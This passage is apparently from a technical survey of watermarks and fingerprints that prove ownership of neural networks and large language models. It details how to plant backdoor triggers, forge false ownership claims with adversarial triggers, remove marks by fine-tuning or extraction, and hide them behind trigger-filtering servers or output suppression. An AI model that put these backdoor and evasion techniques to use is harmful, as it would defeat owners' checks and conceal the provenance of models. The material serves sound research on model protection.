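Liu and colleagues tested the attack on several ownership schemes, including the one by Adi and colleagues, using 100 triggers each time. They considered three ways for a judge to set the threshold. A lenient judge uses the highest match rate among independent models on honest triggers, a strict judge uses the lowest match rate among known copies, and a moderate judge takes an average of both groups. The table shows the results for the scheme by Adi and colleagues when the accuser's and victim's models differed in both design and training data.

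| Victim's model | Matches on the accuser's triggers | Lenient threshold | Moderate threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.3% | 10.0% | 29.0% | 48.0% |
| Classifier for ten ImageNet classes | 72.6% | 15.0% | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, on facial features | 68.4% | 25.7% | 42.4% | 59.0% |

The false claim succeeded at every threshold against one of the six schemes in the experiment, and at the moderate threshold against the other five. The accuser does not need a good model. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough at the moderate threshold to claim ownership of one with 86.3% accuracy.

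Requiring 90% of the triggers to match, as in the example for Verify, would have stopped the claims against the ImageNet classifier and Amazon. But it would also stop some claims against real copies, since the strict threshold for CIFAR-10 shows that a real copy sometimes matched on only 48% of the triggers.

Methods that identify a model without planting anything in it have a similar problem. They compare how two models respond to chosen test inputs and treat close agreement as a sign of copying. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, made test images so easy that independent models all classified them correctly with high confidence. On a set of dog photographs, this reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the test now rated independent models as more similar than real copies.

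### Defences against false claims

A judge can train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If these models also give the outputs the accuser expects, the triggers do not prove ownership. Liu and colleagues consider this one of the more effective defences, but an accuser who can submit claims repeatedly may learn enough about the judge's models to craft triggers that avoid them. They therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

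The judge could also choose the triggers, so that the accuser could not craft them. Every owner would then have to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though most models never end up in a dispute.

Potential victims can protect themselves through adversarial training, which is training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this reduced matches on the accuser's triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%. That is below the strict threshold but above the moderate one, so a judge using the moderate one would still accept the false claim. The model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, and Liu and colleagues report that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as usual.

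Generating triggers from a secret key, as in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, could close much of the gap. If a judge regenerates the whole set from that key, an accuser cannot alter individual images and can only try one key after another, with the tiny odds calculated above. Deriving each label from its own image is not enough, because an accuser could make many images and keep those whose labels happen to support the claim. Chain&Hash, a fingerprint for language models, avoids this by hashing all the questions together, so changing one question changes the answers to the others.

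To compare unmarked models, Shao and colleagues require the test results to match a signature that the owner fixed in advance, not just resemble the owner's model. In their experiments, the method blocked every false claim, flagged no independent models as copies and recognised all the actual copies.

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* builds a signature checker into the model, which provides another kind of evidence. On CIFAR-10, the marked model gave the expected output on 14% of the triggers without a valid signature and on 100% with one. The signature would have no effect on an independent model, which has no checker, so an auditor could test the triggers with and without a valid signature to distinguish a marked model from one fooled by adversarial images.

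The same paper uses the method to trace leaks. Each of 100 simulated customers received a copy with its own secret key and its own labels for the same trigger images. Every copy's predictions matched its own labels perfectly. For CIFAR-10, they matched another customer's labels 10.04% of the time on average and 23% at most, which is no more than chance would produce among 9,900 pairs.

The paper proves that outsiders cannot detect the checker, that nobody can imitate it without the secret key, and that it survives any change to the classifier. But these proofs assume that the opponent has only black-box access and leaves the checker in place. The paper's example is a thief who steals the model through malware or with an insider's help. Such a thief would have the files and could delete the checker, keeping a working classifier without the watermark.

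Most of these defences also depend on institutions that owners cannot create alone, such as a timestamp service, a registry or a judge with the resources to train comparison models. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamped commitment. Shao and colleagues' method relies on a trusted third party to register models and settle disputes, but they write that there are still "no mature legal provisions" for this role.

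## Testing whether a watermark survives removal attempts

The unremovability proof by Adi and colleagues assumes that removing a watermark takes as much work as training a new model. Researchers test this for real watermarks by trying to remove the mark from a network, as a thief would, and measuring how much of it remains.

### What a fair test measures

A thief could erase any watermark by setting all the network's weights to zero, but the model would then be useless. A test therefore has to measure both the share of triggers that still receive their target labels and the accuracy on normal inputs. *WAFFLE* (Tekgul, Xia and colleagues, 2020) defines a watermark as robust if, after an attack, either the owner can still verify it or the model's accuracy has collapsed.

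The result also depends on the thief's resources. Someone with plenty of labelled data and computing power could train their own model, so it would prove little if they managed to remove a watermark. Tekgul and colleagues studied federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without handing over their data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each of 100 clients had 500 images. The watermark withstood fine-tuning, pruning and attempts to reconstruct the triggers as long as no more than ten clients, with 5,000 images between them, worked together to remove it.

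Finally, the tester has to decide how many matches count as survival. With 100 randomly labelled triggers and ten classes, an unmarked model would match on 24 or more about once in 25,000 tests. A watermark whose match rate has fallen to 24% therefore fails a threshold of 80% but is still good evidence of copying. However, a low threshold makes it easier to claim someone else's model falsely by crafting triggers, so an owner cannot set the threshold by the probability of chance matches alone.

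### Fine-tuning

Adi and colleagues tried four kinds of fine-tuning, giving their simulated thief as many training images and passes through the data as the owner had used.

| Test | Output layer at the start | Layers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune last layer | Kept | Output layer only |
| Fine-tune all layers | Kept | All |
| Retrain last layer | Reset to random numbers | Output layer only |
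| Retrain all layers | Reset to random numbers | All |

Watermarks embedded from the start of training matched on roughly the same share of triggers after all four tests. Watermarks added to a finished network did no better in any test and sometimes much worse. The largest loss came on CIFAR-100, when the thief reset the output layer and retrained the whole network. Accuracy on normal images was nearly the same for both kinds of network, so an owner who can embed the watermark from the start should do so.

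Adi and colleagues also adapted watermarked networks to new tasks. After 20 passes through STL-10, another image dataset, a CIFAR-10 network still matched on 72% of its triggers and a CIFAR-100 network on 62%. An ImageNet network adapted to CIFAR-10 matched on only 24%, but chance would give 0.1% with a thousand classes. They had to restore the original output layer to measure these matches, and an owner could not do that if a thief offered the model only as an online service.

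These attacks were fairly gentle. The thief fine-tuned at the final learning rate of the original training, one hundredth of the starting rate, so each step changed the network very little. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) found that longer training and higher learning rates remove watermarks faster.

A watermark's survival also depends on which images the thief uses for fine-tuning. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (2025) tested five schemes, including the one by Adi and colleagues. After fine-tuning had weakened a watermark, further training on the owner's original data could restore it without showing the network any triggers, depending on the type of trigger. A test that fine-tunes on the owner's data may therefore make a watermark look more durable than it is. In one such test by Adi and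 colleagues, an ImageNet network kept all its triggers after fine-tuning on ImageNet.

### Removal without labelled data

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested content, noise and abstract-image watermarks against a thief who had no correct labels and knew nothing about the triggers. The thief had half as many images as the standard training set, all of the kind the network classifies, and used 20,000 to 30,000 queries to get labels for them from the marked network.

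The experiments tested two attacks. In the first, model extraction, the thief trained a new network on the watermarked network's answers. In the second, the thief had the stolen network file and cleaned it. The thief first pushed the network's weights towards zero, which discourages special rules that apply to few inputs, and then fine-tuned it to restore accuracy. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

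| Watermark | Triggers matched after extraction | Owner's training time | Extraction time | Cleaning time for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 8.1% | 166 minutes | 244 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Noise | 3.4% | 178 minutes | 208 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Abstract images | 20% | 112 minutes | 158 minutes | 33 minutes |

Extraction reduced accuracy by up to 3.7 percentage points. On MNIST, it reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points and left 8.5% to 9.6% of the triggers working, about the chance rate. The abstract images survived extraction best on CIFAR-10, where they still matched at twice the chance rate.

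Removing the watermark from the model file took 11% to 29% of the owner's training time, far less than training a new model. But staying within one point of the marked network's accuracy took the thief 123 to 190 minutes, or 69% to 170% of the owner's time. Judged by computing time alone, these watermarks came close to meeting the standard. The thief mainly saved on labelled data. This saving doesn't count under the formal definition, where the thief's computing time is limited but correct labels are freely available. Shafieinejad and colleagues argue that collecting and labelling data is a large part of a model's cost.

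The cleaning attack also relied on the owner's triggers, which a real thief would not know. Shafieinejad and colleagues stopped the first stage when matches on those triggers had dropped far enough. As a substitute for this check, they trained a second network to recognise watermarked models from their weights and activity. For content watermarks on MNIST, they trained it on 294 marked and unmarked networks, and it classified 33 others without error. Training hundreds of networks takes little computation for handwritten digits but would defeat the purpose of stealing a model that is expensive to train.

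### Eleven schemes under the same attacks

Designers tend to test their own watermarks against only a few attacks. Lee and colleagues ran the same attacks on eleven schemes and five image datasets, which gave them 55 watermarked networks. Their simulated attacker had the stolen model and half of the standard test images, plus unrelated images that the model labelled. An attack counted as a success only if accuracy fell by no more than five points.

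They also considered a better-informed thief who knows what kind of triggers the owner used but has never seen the triggers themselves. This thief generates imitation triggers and trains the model to give them other labels. The table shows the share of the owner's triggers that still worked on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, trigger type known | Extraction | Extraction, trigger type known | Pruning |
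|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content added to images | 24.5% | 26.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Noise added to images | 99.1% | 3.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Unrelated images | 99.1% | 17.3% | 95.3% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Abstract images | 60% | 54% | 24% | 27% | 100% |

Across all 55 networks, ordinary fine-tuning pushed 19 watermarks below 10% and 36 below 80%. Extraction pushed 16 below 10% and 26 below 80%, while pruning pushed only seven below 80%. Lee and colleagues pruned by deleting the smallest weights in the fully connected layers, whereas the pruning that removed early backdoors targeted neurons that were inactive on normal inputs.

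Knowing the trigger type helped the thief most when the triggers were easy to imitate. The thief's generator reproduced noise well, and noise watermarks lost almost all their matches. It imitated written content poorly, and it made little difference to watermarks based on abstract images, which have no common pattern to copy.

To find out why some watermarks last longer, Lee and colleagues measured how much a trigger image has to change before the network gives a different answer. On CIFAR-10, this margin was larger for noise and unrelated images than for the two schemes that were weakest against fine-tuning. They also suggest giving all triggers the same label, so that the network learns a general rule instead of memorising separate cases. A shared label cannot be the whole explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' content triggers have one too. The advice also conflicts with using a watermark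 as evidence in court, where random labels protect against accidental matches.

The attacks succeeded less often on the two datasets with the most classes, because they usually lowered the model's accuracy by more than five points. Under Tekgul and colleagues' rule, these watermarks survived, but the thief had only 50 test images per class on CIFAR-100 and might have done better with more.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a watermark is robust. When the informed thief fine-tuned one traffic-sign network, 99.77% of its unrelated-image triggers still worked. After Lee and colleagues left the extra images out of the thief's training data, the figure dropped to 0% with no loss of accuracy. At least five of the eleven schemes failed against kinds of attack that their designers had tried and reported as unsuccessful.

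### Servers that hide the watermark

A thief can also leave the watermark in place and interfere with the owner's test. Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, examined two ways of doing this against abstract-image watermarks.

An attacker can steal several models for the same task from different owners and return the majority answer. Only one of the models has learned any given trigger, so the others usually outvote it. Hitaj and Mancini trained seven MNIST networks, each with its own ten triggers. On average, an owner who queried the combined service got the expected label for at most 25.5% of their triggers. With three networks, the figure was 34%.

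Hitaj and Mancini conclude that the owner could not make a convincing claim, but this is largely because each owner had so few triggers. An unmarked model would match on three or more out of ten about 7% of the time. If an owner had 100 triggers and matched on 25, the chance would be below one in 50,000. For seven ImageNet models, they expect a match rate of around 15%. With a thousand classes, 15 matches out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence, because an unmarked model would average 0.1 matches. Voting therefore defeats an owner who insists on a high match rate, but an owner who planted enough triggers can still make a convincing claim by comparing the result with chance.

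The other way is to screen the queries. Hitaj and Mancini trained a small detector to separate normal photographs from likely triggers, using features that the stolen network had learned. If the detector flags a query, the server returns a random label. Training took under two minutes on a laptop, and detectors built on five ImageNet networks were 93% to 96% accurate.

Screening can stop the test completely, since random answers match only at the chance rate. It can also give customers wrong answers. If the detectors' mistakes were spread evenly, 4% to 7% of normal queries would get a random answer, which would almost always be wrong with a thousand classes. Lee and colleagues avoided most of this damage by setting their filter to flag at most 0.1% of the normal images used to build it. The filter still told triggers from normal images with at least 85% accuracy for 38 of the 55 networks.

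The filter's accuracy varied widely with the type of trigger. On CIFAR-10, it was 98.6% for content triggers and 99.6% for noise, but only 67.5% for abstract images and 49.7%, no better than chance, for unrelated images. The scheme that resisted the filter best used ordinary images from the training distribution as triggers, which have nothing unusual for a server to detect. Against this scheme, the filter reached 85% accuracy on only one of the five collections.

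### Why extraction loses the watermark

Fine-tuning has to overwrite a watermark that is already in the network. In extraction, the thief trains a new network from scratch on the watermarked network's answers to queries, so the new network can learn the watermark only from those answers. If the thief sends only normal queries, none of the answers show how the watermarked network responds to triggers.

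Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, illustrate this with a task that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. The correct output is 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. As a watermark, the network should also output 1 when x₂ = −1, which never happens in normal use. A small network can do both by computing a score

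s = x₁ + 2 × max(x₂, 0) − max(x₂ + 2, 0) + 1

and returning 1 if s is positive. For normal inputs, the formula simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives the correct answer. For x₂ = −1, it simplifies to x₁, which is positive, so the watermark works.

A thief who queries this network with normal inputs and trains a copy on the answers gets approximately

s′ = 0.96 × x₁ + 1.08 × max(x₂, 0) − 1.

The copy is almost as accurate on normal inputs. But when x₂ = −1, its score is at most −0.04, so it returns 0 and the watermark is gone. The thief did not need to know that the watermark existed.

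Larger networks show a similar separation. Jia and colleagues trained an MNIST network with a small white square as the trigger and recorded which of its 32 hidden neurons became active. Triggered images activated fewer neurons than normal digits did, and different ones. An owner can add a watermark without losing accuracy because the network has spare capacity, which also makes it possible for a thief to copy the rest of the network without the watermark.

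### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues responded by forcing the network to use the same features for triggers and normal inputs. The owner adds a trigger to images from one class and labels them as a very different target class. The owner then trains the network so that its internal response to these images resembles its response to real members of the target class. A copy that learns to recognise the target class should then learn the trigger too.

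To measure the resemblance, they use the soft nearest neighbour loss. Suppose aᵢ is the list of values inside the network for image i, and each image belongs either to the triggered group or to the normal one. The loss is

−average over i of log(Σ exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖² / T) ÷ Σ exp(−‖aᵢ − aₖ‖² / T)),

where j runs over the other images in the same group as i, and k over all other images. The setting T controls how much distant images count. If nearly all the close neighbours of an image are from its own group, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If the groups are mixed and half the total comes from each, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Owners usually train a network to reduce a loss, but here they increase this one so that the groups overlap, while still training the network to classify correctly.

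Jia and colleagues assumed a strong thief who has the owner's training images without their labels and knows the network's design, but not the trigger. Copies made by this thief gave the target label for more than 38% of inputs containing the trigger on average, compared with less than 10% for an ordinary watermark. At that rate, the owner could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. The marked networks lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average.

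A confidence level of 95% allows one false accusation in 20 tests of innocent models, so an owner would want more queries before going to court. The watermark was also weak in some of the original networks. When Lee and colleagues embedded it with Jia's own code, it worked on 100% of triggers for MNIST but only 62.76% for CIFAR-100 and 15.54% for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 4.57%. In the extracted copy, the figure was 52.02%, higher than in the network it was copied from, which suggests that results from a single network are unreliable.

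Later designs are meant to link the watermark more closely to the main task. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes MEA-Defender as a successor to entangled watermarks that builds its triggers from features of normal inputs. According to *DeepTracer*, MEA-Defender has difficulty when a service returns labels without probabilities, and the original entangled watermarks reduce performance on the main task. DeepTracer was designed to link the watermark to the main task at every stage, from input features to outputs, so that even a copy trained only on labels would learn the watermark.

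A watermark must survive both model extraction and the thief's later attempts to remove it from the copy. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) showed that eight earlier removal methods failed against entangled watermarks, but a new method designed for them reduced the success rate of existing black-box watermarks by at least 88.79%. The paper also proposes a replacement watermark that keeps the triggers close together in the copy's internal representation.

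*T2S* (2026) takes a more direct approach, in which the owner makes a simulated stolen copy, measures its error on the triggers, and uses this error to adjust the original network. In the paper's experiments, the watermark survived several extraction attacks and later attempts to remove it from the copies. T2S has not had the independent testing that exposed weaknesses in the earlier schemes.

Other methods avoid entanglement but have drawbacks. Bansal and colleagues describe a scheme by Lukas and colleagues in which the owner looks for adversarial examples that transfer to copies of the model. It survives extraction, but the owner has to train 72 models to find suitable triggers. Szyller and colleagues instead had the service give wrong answers to a few randomly chosen queries, so that a thief would train the watermark into the copy. This gives no protection if the thief steals the model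 file, because the original network does not contain the watermark.

### Certified watermarks

These tests can show only that particular attacks failed. Bansal and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that the watermark will survive any change to the network's weights up to a certain size. They measure this size by squaring the change in each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root.

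The guarantee applies to a modified version of the ownership test. The tester makes many copies of the suspect network, adds random noise to the weights of each, measures how many triggers each copy matches, and uses the median match rate as the result. A small change to the suspect network's weights barely alters the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot alter the median much.

If the noise has standard deviation σ and the thief's change has size at most ε, the median after the change is at least the original network's Φ(−ε/σ) quantile, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ε = σ, this is the 16th percentile. So if 84% of the original's noisy copies match on at least 90 of 100 triggers, no change of that size can push the median below 90. For ε = 2σ, the guarantee falls to about the 2nd percentile, and for larger changes it soon becomes useless.

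To make the noisy copies perform well, the owner also adds noise during training, averaging over 100 random draws for each trigger. This reduced accuracy, so Bansal and colleagues trained normally for the first five passes to recover some of it.

The watermark is guaranteed to survive only small changes to a large network's weights. Bansal and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of at most 1 on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. A total change of size 1, spread evenly, alters each weight by only about 0.0003. They consider their guarantee substantial compared with what such a method could achieve, but a thief can exceed the limit by training longer or taking larger steps. Extraction produces an entirely new set of weights, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark does not survive extraction from scratch.

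The certified test also requires the suspect network's weights, so an owner cannot run it on an online service. The owner can still use the ordinary trigger test, but without the guarantee. In experiments, Bansal and colleagues' watermark also lasted longer than earlier ones under the trigger test.

### What undetectable backdoors imply

A thief who could not tell whether a model had a watermark would not know whether to try removing it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that undetectable backdoors are possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, the trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input, the same kind of trigger that *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* uses for its watermark. Outsiders cannot produce a valid signature, so with only black-box access they cannot distinguish the backdoored model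 from a normal one.

The owner can still test for the watermark, because undetectability applies only to people without the key. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that someone who has seen triggered inputs still cannot make new ones. In a dispute, the owner could therefore show a judge several triggered inputs without revealing how to make others.

An undetectable watermark can still be removed, because a copy made by extraction loses it. Secrecy and survival conflict because a copy trained on normal queries can inherit a watermark only if the watermark affects the answers to those queries. Entangled watermarks survive extraction better for this reason, but they cannot be completely undetectable in this sense.

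Fu and Li's dormant watermark, which responds only after the owner changes the weights with a secret key, has the same conflict. Fu and Li describe it as immune to extraction because an extracted copy reveals nothing about the watermark. They prove that another network can give almost the same normal answers without responding to the owner's key. This protects the secret, but the owner may be unable to recognise the copy.

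A thief who can inspect the weights may also be able to detect the signature construction. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* left open whether a backdoor added through normal training could be both non-replicable and undetectable under inspection. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) achieves both for networks that the planter has obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that they work as before but nobody can learn their secrets by reading them. Without obfuscation, anyone who inspected the network could see the secret key.

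## Marking a large language model

A large language model writes text instead of choosing a class. It reads a prompt and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains tens of thousands of words and word fragments. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To mark the model, its owner chooses a prompt as the trigger and a target response instead of a target label. The target response is a string that the model should write when it receives the trigger.

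An unmarked language model matches its triggers by chance much less often than an unmarked classifier does. With ten randomly labelled triggers and ten classes, an unmarked classifier matches on two or more about a quarter of the time. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) found that unmarked language models gave the target responses with a probability below one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, two or more of ten triggers would match by luck only about 4.5 times in 100,000, so the researchers accept two matches as proof.

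Many developers publish a model's weights under a licence that forbids, for example, commercial use, so the suspect may have obtained the model legally and then broken the terms. The suspect also has more ways to change the model. They may have fine-tuned it, compressed it, or merged it with other models by averaging their weights. If they offer it as an online service, they can also filter prompts and answers and add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's prompt.

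Even when a suspect publishes a model's weights, comparing them with the original's does not reliably show whether the model was derived from it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured the distance between the weights of various models and those of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Three unrelated models had distances of 115 to 145. Models fine-tuned from Llama 2 had distances of 0.7 to 189, so some were further away than the unrelated ones.

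Researchers usually call an ownership mark in a language model a fingerprint, because "watermark" mostly refers to a pattern in the text that a model writes. Text watermarks help check whether a machine wrote a passage, and some also help a company check whether a competitor trained a model on its outputs. An owner uses a fingerprint to check whether another model is a modified copy of its own.

### Instructional Fingerprinting step by step

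Early text backdoors used short triggers, such as the meaningless word "cf". *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* found that these rarely survive fine-tuning. Ten out of eleven fine-tuned models no longer responded to "cf" at all. The paper instead uses long, strange prompts written as instructions.

The owner starts by making ten secret prompts. Each contains a random string of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and tokens from the model's vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The target response for all ten is the Japanese word for hedgehog. Ordinary users have no reason to type such a prompt, and a thief is unlikely to guess one.

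The owner then adds five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers for each secret prompt, for a total of 60 training examples. The ordinary examples keep the model from producing nonsense. Planting the fingerprint in a model with 13 billion weights took less than a minute on one graphics processor, while an earlier method could take 280 minutes.

In the version that works best for online services, the training loss covers only the response. If the prompt is x and the response consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the loss is

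−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The model therefore learns to write the response after the secret, but does not learn to predict the random secret itself. Training on the secret too made the model worse at ordinary tasks and the fingerprint easier to erase.

The wording around the secret also matters. In the paper's dialogue template, a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message and mentions that it is a fingerprint. The assistant replies that, based on its fingerprint, the message is the hedgehog word. This dialogue is closer to text the model already predicts well, so training starts at a loss of about 1 instead of more than 3. The resulting fingerprint lasts longer and does less damage to the model.

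The owner can store the fingerprint in two main ways. One is to train all the weights. To test a suspect model, the owner only has to send it the secret prompts and count the target responses. The other is to train only the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token, and a small add-on called an adapter. The owner publishes the model but keeps the adapter secret. To test a suspect model, the owner combines its embedding table with the secret adapter and all the other weights from the original release.

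| What the owner trains | Template | Can the owner test an online service? | Triggers that still worked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | Secret and one keyword | Yes | 32% to 78%, depending on the model |
| All weights | Dialogue | Yes | 100% in eleven of twelve cases, 75% in the other |
| Embeddings and adapter | Secret and one keyword | No, the test needs the weights | 100% for all eleven models |

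The adapter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the test uses only the suspect model's embedding table and none of its other weights. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and normally leaves the embedding table unchanged, in which case the fine-tuning cannot affect the test.

In the version for online services, ordinary instructions never produced the target response, but prompts with a different secret from the same sources sometimes did, in up to 35.7% of cases for one fine-tuned model. The shared response is another weakness because a thief who discovers it can block all ten triggers by filtering out one word. The response can also appear without a trigger. When four marked models each generated 2,000 texts from an empty prompt, the word appeared in one text. Russinovich and colleagues report that it appeared three times in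 10,000 outputs, and more often after a small change to the opening.

The paper also reports that three fingerprints planted one after another in the same model all still worked after fine-tuning. Developers who build on each other's models could therefore each leave a mark, but they would need dated commitments or a trusted third party to show who came first.

### Different answers and changing system prompts

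Later methods keep the secret prompts but change what they contain or how the owner trains the model on them. Cai and colleagues build the secret from tokens that the model rarely saw during training. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affects the model's performance less. This is probably because ordinary text hardly uses those tokens.

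Chain&Hash, a method by Russinovich and his co-authors, gives each question its own answer. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". A cryptographic hash of the question, all ten questions and the full list of answers selects the answer for each question. This limits false claims of ownership. It also means that a thief can't filter out the mark by blocking a single word, and answers like "Sure" are too common to block.

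Chain&Hash was also designed for models that run behind a system prompt. If the operator tells a model to talk like a pirate, it may begin its answer with different words, and a test that looks for the target response at the start will fail. Russinovich and colleagues therefore trained the model on each question with many system prompts but the same target response. They also put a few random tokens before and after the questions to teach the model to ignore changes in the surrounding text.

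They then tried seven system prompts. Some of these made the fingerprint fail completely when the model hadn't had the varied training. After that training, questions made of random tokens still produced the target response with more than 99% probability, and natural questions produced it with an average probability of 82.8%. In the same test of Instructional Fingerprinting, telling the model to be courteous cut the probability of the target response to less than 4%, and most other system prompts reduced it to almost nothing.

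Fine-tuning made the Chain&Hash mark harder to test for but rarely erased it. In most cases, the owner needed no more than 25 rounds of the ten questions to have a 99% chance of two matches. The worst case, with natural questions and an operator who required every answer to start with "ANSWER:", took 270 rounds. But the false positive rate of 4.5 in 100,000 applies to a single round. If an unmarked model gives each target response once in a thousand tries, a test of 270 rounds has about a 72% chance of matching at least two of the ten questions. An owner who repeats the questions therefore has to raise the threshold, although most unmarked models in the experiments had match rates much lower than one in a thousand.

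In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues put a secret trigger in the system prompt that makes the model name its developer when someone asks about its identity. They trained four models of 7 to 13 billion weights with LoRA, using 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. All four gave the planted answer every time with the trigger and never without it. Training took two to four minutes, and for two of the models, 10 to 20 examples with the trigger were enough.

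Further fine-tuning on general instructions mostly preserved these backdoors, while fine-tuning on computer code weakened some of them. Li and colleagues conclude that the models' general abilities barely changed, but one model's accuracy on a sentiment test ranged from 72% to 86% depending on which of four useful backdoors it carried. The main limitation in ownership disputes is that the owner has to control the system prompt to run the test. An operator who serves a stolen model with a fixed system prompt can prevent this.

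### Planting thousands of fingerprints

Like a classifier's triggers, each fingerprint may stop working once someone has seen it in a test. An owner who gives copies to many customers also needs different fingerprints to tell the copies apart. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore looked for a way to plant as many as possible. When the fingerprints paired natural English prompts with random responses, the model's benchmark scores fell significantly beyond 256 fingerprints. The original model assigns such responses an extremely low probability, so training has to change it a great deal to produce them.

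Nasery and colleagues choose responses that are unusual but sensible. The owner gives a prompt to the original model and sorts the possible next tokens by probability. The owner skips the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. For a prompt about the best pet for a small flat, the owner might skip "cat" and "fish" and choose "ferret". Nasery and colleagues used this method to plant 24,576 fingerprints in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, without a significant drop in benchmark scores.

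Sensible responses also make chance matches more likely. An unrelated model could match up to a third of the time if it always chose one of the three candidates. Nasery and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the risk of a false positive. If the test requires 60% of the fingerprints to match, the owner must test 98 fingerprints to keep this risk below one in a million. Chain&Hash needs far fewer, but an owner who has planted thousands has enough. When Nasery and colleagues planted 8,192 fingerprints and then fine-tuned the model on general instructions, more than 60% still worked.

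To protect the model's abilities, they mix its own earlier outputs into the training data and, after each training step, move the weights three quarters of the way back to their original values. With 1,024 fingerprints, these measures raised the average benchmark score from 58.0 to 61.1 but lowered the share of fingerprints that survived fine-tuning from 97% to 77%.

Customers could also find the fingerprints by comparing their copies' answers. If the copies had no fingerprints in common, any disagreement would reveal one. Nasery and colleagues instead give each fingerprint to each copy at random, with a probability of 24.3% in their experiment. Suppose there are 2,048 fingerprints and three customers suppress every answer on which their copies differ. On average, all three copies share 2,048 × 0.243³, or about 29 fingerprints, and these still work. An uninvolved customer's copy would contain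 only about seven of those 29, so the owner can identify at least one culprit. Catching larger groups requires many more fingerprints, but those groups also have to run more models for every answer.

Someone who controls how the model's words are selected can still suppress fingerprints that use natural responses. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tested a model with 16 such fingerprints and suppressed all of them, while the model's performance on ordinary tasks fell by less than 5%. Russinovich and colleagues found that system prompts such as the pirate instruction also reduced the fingerprints' success rate, from 100% to below 10%. A training option raised the rate to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably in ordinary use.

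### Surviving a merge

Merging combines models that developers have fine-tuned from the same base, for example one for mathematics and one for conversation. A common formula is

merged weights = base + α₁ × (model 1 − base) + α₂ × (model 2 − base) + …,

where the numbers α set each model's share. A fingerprint is part of the difference between the owner's model and the base, so merging weakens it along with everything else the owner added. If six models have equal shares, only a sixth of the fingerprint's change to the weights remains.

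*MergePrint* (2024) presents a fingerprint designed to survive model merging. The owner could still verify it after six models were merged in equal shares. In another experiment, two of three merged models carried different fingerprints, and both still worked in the merged model, so each owner could show that it contains their work.

### Strange triggers and natural triggers

Trigger prompts made of random characters almost never occur in normal use, but a server can easily recognise and reject them. Natural sentences pass such a filter, but an ordinary user may type one and get the planted response.

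Servers can spot strange prompts by their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. In *Construction-Driven Injection*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a mean perplexity of 1,302 for garbled triggers like those of Instructional Fingerprinting. But they also cite a study in which natural English triggers at the end of a sentence produced false activations about 60% of the time.

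Three designs from 2026 are meant as compromises. *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to give a planted response only when a prompt has both a certain style, such as computer code or Shakespearean prose, and a hidden cue, such as a variable with a special kind of name. The training prompts have both features, only one of them, or neither. If one trigger leaks, the owner can make new ones by the same rule, but all triggers share one response, so a thief who discovers it can filter it out.

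In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) mark a model by training it on more than 300 short texts they wrote about six invented people in two related families, rather than by teaching it a fixed response. The texts describe the people's jobs, habits and relationships. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the original second half.

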